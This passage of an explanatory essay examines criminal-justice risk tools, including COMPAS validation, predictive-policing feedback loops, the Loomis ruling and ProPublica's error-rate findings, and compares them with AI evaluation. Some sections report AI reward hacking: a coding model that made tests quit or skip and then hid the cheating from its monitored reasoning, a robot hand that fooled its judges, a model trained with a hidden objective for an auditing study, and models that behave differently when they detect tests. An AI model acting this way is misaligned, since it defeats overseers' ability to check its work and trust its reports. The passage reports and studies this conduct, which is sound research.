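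Detained defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because judges see things that the data omit. Suppose a judge detains a man who threatened a witness in the courtroom, and the file lists only his age and convictions. The released men who match him on paper are probably safer than he is. A tool trained on them would underestimate his risk, and a test on the same data would not reveal the error.

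Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear the cases of 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest to detain. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released, so the researchers can compare how many in each group failed after release without guessing what a detained person would have done. The comparison works only if the court assigns similar defendants to both judges, and it gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

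*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges who set bail. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues also recognized that the label could make the judges look worse than they were. A judge who cares especially about violent crime, or about racial inequity, will release and detain different people from an algorithm that predicts a single outcome. If researchers score both on that outcome alone, part of the algorithm's advantage comes from the choice of outcome.

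The problem has lasted longer than the argument over risk scores. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes researchers still working on it for AI systems in settings where people currently make the decisions, including criminal justice.

### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur to help commanders decide where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and a patrol records one crime for every ten visits to either. Because past patrols visited district A more often, the records hold 60 crimes from A and 40 from district B. A commander who divides the next 1,000 visits in proportion sends 600 to A and 400 to B. The patrols record 60 and 40 new crimes, the totals become 120 and 80, and the forecast looks exactly right. A commander who instead sends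 all 1,000 visits to the district with more recorded crime gets 100 new records from A and none from B. District A then has 80 percent of the recorded crime but still only half of the actual crime.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California, using a national health survey to estimate how many people took drugs in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use varied little, yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum later explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors, on these records for every day of 2011. The resulting patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white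 residents. When Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the software sent patrols, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the same places.

This was a simulation that used none of PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes. It also assumed that people commit drug offences where they live, as Lum acknowledges in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol conceded that drug crime data can reflect selective enforcement. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts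 chose the locations. The software may well have been no worse than the analysts, but analysts often work from the same records as the software, so the comparison can't show that either sent patrols to the right places.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this feedback mathematically, using an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, visits that district and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. If visits find crime 10 percent of the time in district A and 11 percent of the time in district B, B's share of the balls, and therefore of the patrols, tends to 100 percent rather than the correct share of about 52 percent.

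The drift can be very slow. In this urn, the number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls to the power 1.1. Starting with 100 of each and ignoring chance, B would need about 30 trillion visits to reach a 90 percent share. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded drug crime. Their estimates of drug use implied that 56.7 percent of patrols should go to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days its share approached 100 percent.

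Crimes that residents report limit the feedback loop, since residents can call the police regardless of where patrols are. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, which is not far from 56.7 percent. But when they simulated PredPol, its forecasts still became inaccurate with reported crimes included. Because police mostly discover drug offences themselves, a runaway loop is a serious worry for those offences and probably less of one for car theft.

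They also found a remedy that requires no access to the software. If patrols go to district A 90 percent of the time, the department throws away 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10 percent of those they discover in district B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates. The remedy depends on officers finding crime in proportion to how much there is, which Lum and Isaac doubted.

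Ensign and colleagues think recidivism tools may have a similar loop, because outcomes are known only for people who are released. If high scores keep a group in jail, its members have no chance to show that they would not have reoffended.

### A wrong label that researchers could measure

The clearest measurement of a wrong label comes from medicine, where researchers had a separate record of what they cared about, which they seldom have in criminal justice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, studied a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the plausible theory that sicker people cost more to treat.

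The researchers obtained the scores, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically for the help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Overall, Black patients cost slightly more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they had many more illnesses, and dividing cost by number of illnesses gives roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care.

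The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races, so testing them against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Removing the disparity in health at each score would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent.

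### Objectives that leave things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar mismatch in machines that act, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for clearing up messes, it may knock over a vase that stands on the quickest route to one, which is a *negative side effect*. Penalizing particular accidents doesn't solve the problem because, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts it, a complex environment has too many kinds of "vases" to list. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes, for example, could switch off its camera.

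*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also covers how to train a system when some of what people want takes too much time or money to check often. Of the problems in the paper, this is the closest to using arrests to measure crime, because developers of risk tools also rely on a record that is easy to get when crime itself is hard to observe.

Reward modelling relies on human judgements because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. Nobody can judge every action during training, so developers train a second model to predict the judgements, and the system learns to score well with that model. The label is then human approval, which can differ from good behaviour much as arrest differs from crime. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put itself between the camera and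 the object, which made it look to the people judging it as though it was grasping.

OpenAI later measured reward hacking in a much more capable system. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues describe training a model to write software, with a reward when its code passed automatic tests. The model learned to collect the reward without doing the work, either by making the program quit before all the tests had run or by making the testing system skip them. A second model, assigned to look for these hacks, caught 95 percent of them when it could read the first model's written reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the actions. The researchers then added the second model's verdict to the reward. With enough training, the first model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

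Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose no longer relying on a single objective. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better, and another responds better to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, the first can score better on average while being far more dangerous.

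In Aligned-PAC, developers write many separate requirements, each with its own measure of error, set of situations and threshold for acceptable error. A car gets no credit for exceeding the requirement about ordinary roads, so doing better there can't make up for failing the one about hazards. The developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others from the same source. They want to minimise the chance that it fails a requirement picked at random.

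Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing this takes. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and a system badly fails a requirement when its error exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1. By their formula, developers can draw 120 new requirements and test the finished system on 35 examples of each, or 4,200 in all. A system that badly fails more than 5 percent of all requirements would then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. If developers change the system in response to the results, they need to test it again on new requirements, unless the analysis accounts for the selection.

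They suggest training repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the requirements the current model fails, and then using a random mixture of the resulting models. They prove that the mixture meets all the training requirements if some model could meet them with room to spare and each round of training reliably finds a good model. They have no general result on how many requirements a system must train on before it will meet new ones. Every guarantee also depends on which requirements the developers thought to include, so a long list of near-duplicates can leave out something important.

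### What a better label can fix

Both debates start from a convenient substitute for what people care about, but the systems differ in how far they can search for its flaws. COMPAS gives the same answers the same score whether or not arrests in the county track crime, and it can't try out alternatives. Fitting a model does involve some searching, and a program that uses ZIP codes because they help predict arrests has, in a sense, found a gap between arrest and crime. But that search ends when the developers finish fitting the model, and it can't affect whom the police arrest. OpenAI's coding model tried out actions, and training reinforced the ones that were rewarded, so the model could find any weakness in the tests.

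Predictive policing falls in between. Its errors can grow, as an agent's can, because forecasts influence where police patrol, and patrols produce the data for the next forecasts. But PredPol did not search for ways to raise a score. A department can also break the loop by discarding some of its records, whereas discarding the records of past hacks would not by itself stop an agent from finding a new one.

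This affects how much a better label helps. With a fixed score, most of the improvement carries over to the predictions, as it did when the health program's manufacturer changed what the score predicted. With an agent, a reward that matches people's intentions in nearly every situation can still fail badly if training finds the exceptions and they earn high reward. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps, so a reward that was good enough for one model may not be for its successor. Better rewards are still useful, but developers also need checks that aren't part of the reward, because OpenAI's monitor became less informative once the model was trained against it.

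Recidivism poses a more basic problem because nobody has the better label. Convictions exclude unproven accusations but usually start with an arrest. Victim surveys include crimes that the police never heard about, but they don't show which released defendant committed them. Studies that ask people about their own offending have mostly followed young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Combining several police measures, in the spirit of Aligned-PAC, would help little if all of them miss the same crimes. A court can instead predict a narrower outcome that it records itself, such as whether a defendant appears for trial. Uneven policing distorts that label much less, but the label leaves out most of what the public fears and would still be missing for people whom judges had detained.

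## Testing a system by its outputs

In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, Northpointe calls its product "a validated fourth generation risk and needs assessment instrument". In practice, "validated" means that researchers compared old scores with later arrests or convictions and found that people with higher scores tended to have more of them. A judge could easily take it to mean that somebody had checked the scores and found them correct. Researchers can validate a tool without knowing how it works, so a company can have its product validated many times and still keep the formula secret.

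### How to calculate an AUC

Most validation studies report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested scored higher than a randomly chosen person who was not. The curve plots the share of rearrested people a tool flags as "high risk" against the share of other people it flags, as the threshold for "high risk" moves.

Suppose seven people have scores from 1 to 10. Three of them, with scores of 8, 6 and 3, were later arrested again. The other four, with scores of 7, 4, 3 and 1, were not. Matching each of the three with each of the four gives 12 pairs. A pair earns one point if the person who was arrested again had the higher score, and half a point if the scores were equal.

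| | No arrest, score 7 | No arrest, score 4 | No arrest, score 3 | No arrest, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New arrest, score 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New arrest, score 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 8.5 points out of 12, so the AUC is 0.71. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a tool that put everyone in the right order would get 1.

AUC measures only how well the scores rank people. The AUC above would be the same whether an 8 meant a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of arrest, so a tool can have a good AUC and still badly overstate everybody's risk. The Illinois parole table that Michael Hakeem checked could have had a respectable AUC even though it predicted too many violations at every score. AUC also depends on who is in the test. It is easy to rank a 19-year-old with a long record above a 60-year-old with none, and much harder to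 rank two 25-year-olds with similar records. The same tool can therefore get a higher AUC in a county where defendants differ more from one another.

### What the validation studies found

Northpointe's guide lists 19 AUCs from seven studies, for outcomes including any new arrest, a new felony arrest and a return to prison.

| People in the study | Number | AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan corrections, pilot | 561 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
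| New York parole, pilot | 553 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| New York probation, pilot | 987 | 0.73 |
| New York probation | 2,328 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Michigan, released prisoners | 25,347 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Michigan probation | 21,101 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| California, released prisoners | 25,009 | 0.65 to 0.70 |

Every study except the California one had Northpointe researchers as authors, and the California study produced the lowest single value. The results are still fairly consistent, and the larger samples make it unlikely that they are a fluke. COMPAS ranks people better than chance. It also did about as well as the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, for which the guide cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69. Those figures are only roughly comparable because they come from other populations.

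Whether an AUC of 0.65 or 0.74 is good is a matter of convention, and the company's conventions have varied. In the guide, Northpointe calls values from 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate" and values from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong". Twelve of the 19 fall in the upper band. In a 2018 statement, equivant referred to an "increasingly accepted" standard of 0.70. By 2019, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, the company was calling anything above 0.64 "good", which includes values that the guide calls "modest to moderate" and that fall below the 2018 standard.

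Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica later collected its data, began using COMPAS in May 2008. The sheriff's office then commissioned Florida State University to test the tool, and Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) describe the test in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. The county's judge was receiving the scores for pretrial decisions, but the researchers knew of no research validating the tool for that use. They matched COMPAS scores to jail records for 5,575 people released in 2009 and compared arrest rates at each risk level rather than calculating an AUC. The table shows the 2,518 people in their twelve-month group, with counts calculated from their percentages.

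| Risk level | People | New arrest within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,523 | 276 | 18 percent |
| Medium | 605 | 232 | 38 percent |
| High | 390 | 238 | 61 percent |

Counting pairs as in the small example, but with the 746 people who had a new arrest and the 1,772 who did not, gives an AUC of about 0.69, in line with Northpointe's studies. The table also shows that an AUC of that size leaves much unexplained. High-risk people were more than three times as likely as low-risk people to have a new arrest, but the low-risk group included more of the people arrested, 276 against 238, because it was much larger.

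Blomberg and colleagues concluded that COMPAS had "high levels of accuracy" for new arrests, violence and missed court dates. Their evidence supports this reasonably well for new arrests in general, if "high" means an AUC near 0.7, but not for missed court dates. In 23 of 50 comparisons, the rate of missed dates did not rise with the score, and over twelve months people with a score of 3 missed court about as often as people with a score of 8 (18 and 19 percent). In one table, 62 percent of the whole sample missed a court date within a year, while in another no score group goes above 22 percent, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The county nonetheless had a report stating that the tool was valid for predicting missed court dates.

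The independent evidence was also weaker than it looked. Blomberg and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Fass, Heilbrun and others as outside support for COMPAS. Northpointe calls the same study "flawed" in its guide, because it had outcomes for only 276 people and only one of the white subjects had reoffended. Northpointe's objection is sound, but it equally weakens the study as evidence in favour of COMPAS.

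In a validation study, a group can also look riskier than it is because its members had more opportunity to break rules. The Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people, and its validation measured whether they broke jail rules. Between 2021 and 2024, people in maximum security broke a rule in 27 percent of stays, compared with 10 percent in minimum security. But maximum-security stays lasted 63 days on average, and minimum-security stays lasted 22. Per day in jail, infractions were only 17 percent more common in maximum security. The AUC was 0.585, though this probably understates how well the full scores predict infractions, because the calculation used only three security levels. Staff may also watch people in maximum security more closely and record more of their infractions, in which case the classification itself would account for some of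 the difference.

### Untrained people and a two-factor formula

An AUC of 0.7 is better than chance, but the courts' alternative to COMPAS was human judgment. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no particular knowledge of crime. According to Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?*, they recruited 400 volunteers online and divided them into groups of 20. Each group read short descriptions of 50 defendants from ProPublica's data and guessed who would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions gave facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences.

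The volunteers were right 63 percent of the time on average, and 67 percent when the researchers pooled each group's answers, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Since 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again, someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 52 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid then built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right 67 percent of the time.

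In its 2018 reply to this study, equivant suggested that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their formula on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. This is a serious danger for a model with dozens of adjustable weights, but a formula with two inputs has little capacity to fit chance patterns in the data. The company also argued that "virtually equal" accuracy confirmed that COMPAS worked. This is right in a narrow sense, because the volunteers' success did not make COMPAS any less accurate. But agencies were paying for the software and putting defendants through a long questionnaire, which raised the question of what they got in return.

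In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues criticized the design of the human test. Christopher Lowenkamp had helped develop the PSA, and the group said it had no ties to Northpointe. Two of their objections were good. The volunteers saw only a handful of facts, nearly all of them strong predictors, whereas a real judge has to work through a thick file full of irrelevant or misleading material. The volunteers also learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and Holsinger and colleagues thought this trained them during the test. The group also suggested that volunteers might have looked up the predictors of crime to earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65 percent. This is possible, but they had no evidence for it.

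Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants, who gave their answers as probabilities. The result held up under the original conditions. Participants were right 64 percent of the time, COMPAS 65 percent, and a formula Lin and colleagues fitted to the same facts 68 percent. Without feedback, the participants' accuracy fell only to 62 percent.

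Feedback improved accuracy much more when the outcome was rare. In a second test, only 11 percent of defendants had a new arrest for violence. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, participants with feedback 83 percent and participants without it 60 percent. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told all participants the overall rate, but they still expected too much violence. Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89 percent of the time, which is why researchers prefer the AUC for rare outcomes.

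Lin and colleagues also gave some participants ten more facts about each person, on subjects such as work and drug use, taken from cases scored with an existing tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. The extra facts hardly helped the participants, but they helped a statistical formula rank people by risk. In one group, 9 percent of people went back to prison. The half that participants thought riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned, compared with 74 percent for the existing tool and 80 percent for the researchers' own formula.

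Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid contested the new results. Still, the original comparison with people now looks like a special case, in which the few facts that mattered were laid out neatly and about half the defendants had a new arrest. The comparison with a two-factor formula has held up better. The later experiments did not show that COMPAS ranked people more accurately than a simple formula using age and criminal record, and Rudin and colleagues report that even powerful machine-learning methods seem to do no better than very simple rules.

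Under American rules of evidence, a court can exclude expert testimony that tells jurors only what they could work out for themselves. Some commentators have also used Dressel and Farid's human comparison to argue that risk scores fall into that category. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* explains this argument and disagrees with it.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the COMPAS assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision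 when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. Courts must sentence people on accurate information, and he could not check the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He was entitled to an individual sentence, but COMPAS reported how groups of people like him had behaved. The tool also took account of sex, which he said a court could not hold against him.

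The secrecy argument had a precedent in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied on parts of a confidential report that the defendant never saw. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis's situation was different because he and the judge had read the same assessment, and neither had seen the formula. Since the scores came from his own answers and from public records, he could check that information and argue that the scores were wrong. The court also accepted the use of sex as a factor because it made the predictions more accurate, and found no sign that the judge had counted Loomis's sex against him.

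The court said Loomis's challenge on individual sentencing might have succeeded if the score had decided the outcome. But the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. The court therefore upheld the sentence but restricted how judges could use the tool in future. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

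In Wisconsin, any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning that makes five points. The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores. The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in the state. Its makers designed it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

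Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court did not understand the tool well enough. The justices had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The weakest part of the ruling is its treatment of equal access. Brandon Garrett, a law professor whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that because of trade secrecy, the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. Equal access in this sense doesn't make the information accurate. The secrecy also undermines the court's reliance on judicial discretion. For example, a judge who wants to give credit for a drug treatment programme needs to know how much the score already reflects drug use and how many points the programme should be worth.

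Checking the inputs is useful but may not be enough. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He couldn't get the decision changed because, without the formula, he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such errors. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a much simpler, published tool, and the man was released and killed a bystander. But with a published formula, anyone who spots a wrong entry can work out what difference it made to the score.

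Northpointe later argued that critics overlooked how much it shared, because every agency that uses COMPAS "already has full access" to the variables, logic and scoring. If so, the agency that ran the assessment in Wisconsin could see how the scores were calculated, and the secrecy mainly affected the defendant and the court.

### Inferring the formula from the scores

Rudin and colleagues used scores from Broward County to test the published equation for the violence score, in which each additional year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. They did this without knowing most of the defendants' answers.

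The analysis started with people who had no criminal history. Their age at first arrest is the same as their current age, and their scores should be close to the lowest possible for their age. They should therefore lie along the bottom edge of a graph of scores against age. If the published equation were exact, that edge would be a straight line, but it was a curve, steep at younger ages and much flatter at older ones.

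| Age | Estimated fall in the violence score for each year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.025 |

A year of age counts about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old. Under the cut-offs for Northpointe's composite norm group, a change of 0.2 spans all of decile 8, so a single birthday could move a young defendant from "high" to "medium" risk.

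The method assumes that each factor contributes to the score separately and that, at most ages, at least one person in the data has the lowest value on every other factor. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, so they could not fully check the second assumption. The edge's smoothness is good evidence that they got its shape right, but they acknowledged that only the company could confirm it.

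The curve also affected the argument about race. ProPublica had used a regression to test whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. It reported that they were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77 percent more likely for violence. But Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so if a regression models age badly, some of the effect of youth can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for treating the effect of age as a straight line. ProPublica's published analysis instead used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but much the same objection applies because the bands treat a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, where the curve is steepest.

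After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without using the person's race. For the violence score, including race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.450 to 0.439. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This undercuts ProPublica's regression but does not affect its separate finding about error rates, which requires no assumption about how the formula works.

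Northpointe replied that its equation was informal and that explaining how it transformed the variables was beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners, but it did not dispute the curve. Rudin and colleagues objected that anybody would take an equation literally, and noted that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

The reply also exposed a mistake by Rudin and colleagues, who had been surprised to find that scores depended only weakly on criminal history. They had counted charges, but Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. When they recalculated with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear. They had also found people with serious records and the lowest possible score, including a man whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. Either someone had entered his details incorrectly, the formula gave his record little weight,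 or the researchers' own data were wrong. The researchers could not tell which from the scores alone, but anyone with the formula and his answers could have done so in a few minutes.

### A 30 percent improvement in Michigan

Prison officials still announce accuracy figures that outsiders can't check. On 1 December 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections was due to begin piloting a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the department expects the system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately, but did not explain how it calculated the figure. Prisoners' security levels affect how freely they can move around and which training and education they can get.

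"30 percent more accurate" could mean several things. Suppose the old system had an AUC of 0.60. Raising that by 30 percent would give 0.78, which would beat every result in Northpointe's table. Closing 30 percent of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect score would give 0.72. Increasing the old system's advantage over chance by 30 percent would give only 0.63. The claim might instead refer to the share of correct predictions, which also depends on how rare violence is.

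The new system uses continually updated data, while the old one relied on scheduled reviews, so a real improvement is plausible. The department is also right to test the tool before deciding whether to use it more widely. But the pilot will be hard to interpret unless the department says which outcome it is measuring and accounts for differences in supervision and time served, which were a problem in Bernalillo County. According to Cartwright, the department had not said publicly what information goes into the assessments or whether staff can override them. It is also unclear how much the tool relies on AI. Recidiviz uses the term for its wider platform, but Michigan does not use it for this tool.

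### Auditing AI models

Like Rudin and colleagues with COMPAS, outside researchers can often see what goes into a commercial language model and what comes out. They can also send the model as many questions as they like, whereas Rudin and colleagues had data only on defendants the county had scored. But COMPAS has a fixed list of questions, while a language model accepts any text, so even millions of tests cover a tiny part of what it might receive in use.

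In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on tests of a system's outputs. Auditors with *black-box* access can only query a system and study its answers. They may find failures, but they have trouble identifying the cause or judging how widely a failure will recur. With *white-box* access, they can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. This lets them search for failures much more efficiently and retrain a copy of the model to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also recommend *outside-the-box* access to things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

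Developers object that sharing weights could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or send their tools to run on the developer's computers, without taking a copy away and under contracts with penalties for leaks. This is a good answer to much of the objection, and a similar arrangement might have helped in *Loomis*. American courts routinely let experts examine trade secrets under orders that forbid them to disclose what they find. But an expert who examined COMPAS would have had a short formula to read, while a language model has billions of weights that an auditor can't understand just by reading them.

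An exercise at Anthropic in 2025 gave some indication of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe training a language model to have an objective for auditors to find. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that predict human approval during training. According to one document, for example, reward models gave higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models and not just a list of habits.

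Four teams who did not know the model's objective had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights and training data. They studied the model's internal features, searched the training data and experimented with the model's behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is very little evidence. The exercise also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the fourth team had neither. The training data were probably an unusually good clue, since they included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data might not include such documents.

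Output tests of AI models face a further difficulty that never arose with risk scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by an expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio, reports that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that they may behave differently in tests than in real use.

COMPAS could be wrong about people who differed from those in its validation studies, and the Wisconsin court was right to worry that nobody had tested it in the state. But the same answers produced the same score whether a judge or a researcher read it. A county could therefore learn a good deal about next year's scores by checking last year's, if its defendants and policing had not changed much. By contrast, when an AI model can distinguish a test from real use, good results may reflect only how it behaves in tests, and running thousands more tests of the same kind won't correct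 that.

A defendant who knows that the COMPAS questionnaire could affect their freedom has a reason to give flattering answers about their friends and temper, and Northpointe included a "lie scale" and a check for random answers. A language model under test is in some ways more like the defendant than the scoring formula, because it too might respond to being assessed.

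## The dispute over fair error rates and what was proved about it

The researchers who validated COMPAS mostly measured how often its predictions were right. In 2016 ProPublica examined its errors and found that the kinds of mistakes it made differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both sides had calculated correctly, and within a few months researchers proved that almost any risk tool would face the same conflict.

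### What ProPublica counted

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They looked up later arrests by name and date of birth, which gave a wrong match in about 4 percent of the cases they checked. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing court. They had enough follow-up to include 7,214 people in the count.

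Larson and colleagues treated a "medium" or "high" rating as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a "low" rating as a prediction that they would not.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| Rated medium or high, of those with no new arrest | 44.9 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Rated low, of those with a new arrest | 28.0 percent | 47.7 percent |
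| Had a new arrest, of those rated medium or high | 63.0 percent | 59.1 percent |

The third row gives the false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated medium or high risk. The fourth row gives the false negative rates, which were higher for white defendants. Both rates come from simple counts, so they avoid the age effect that complicates ProPublica's regression.

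Some of the reporters' other claims were weaker. Angwin and colleagues called COMPAS "remarkably unreliable" at forecasting violence because only 20 percent of the people it flagged for violence had a violent arrest. But only 11 percent of the whole sample had one, so the tool had modest success. The people it flagged were about 1.7 times as likely as the average defendant to have a violent arrest.

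The data also contained a mistake, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) credits Matias Barenstein with finding. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people with no new arrest, so it kept too many people who had been rearrested. This makes the rearrest rates in the table too high, and probably the figures in the last row too. It does not affect the false positive rates, which involve only people with no new arrest.

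### The reply

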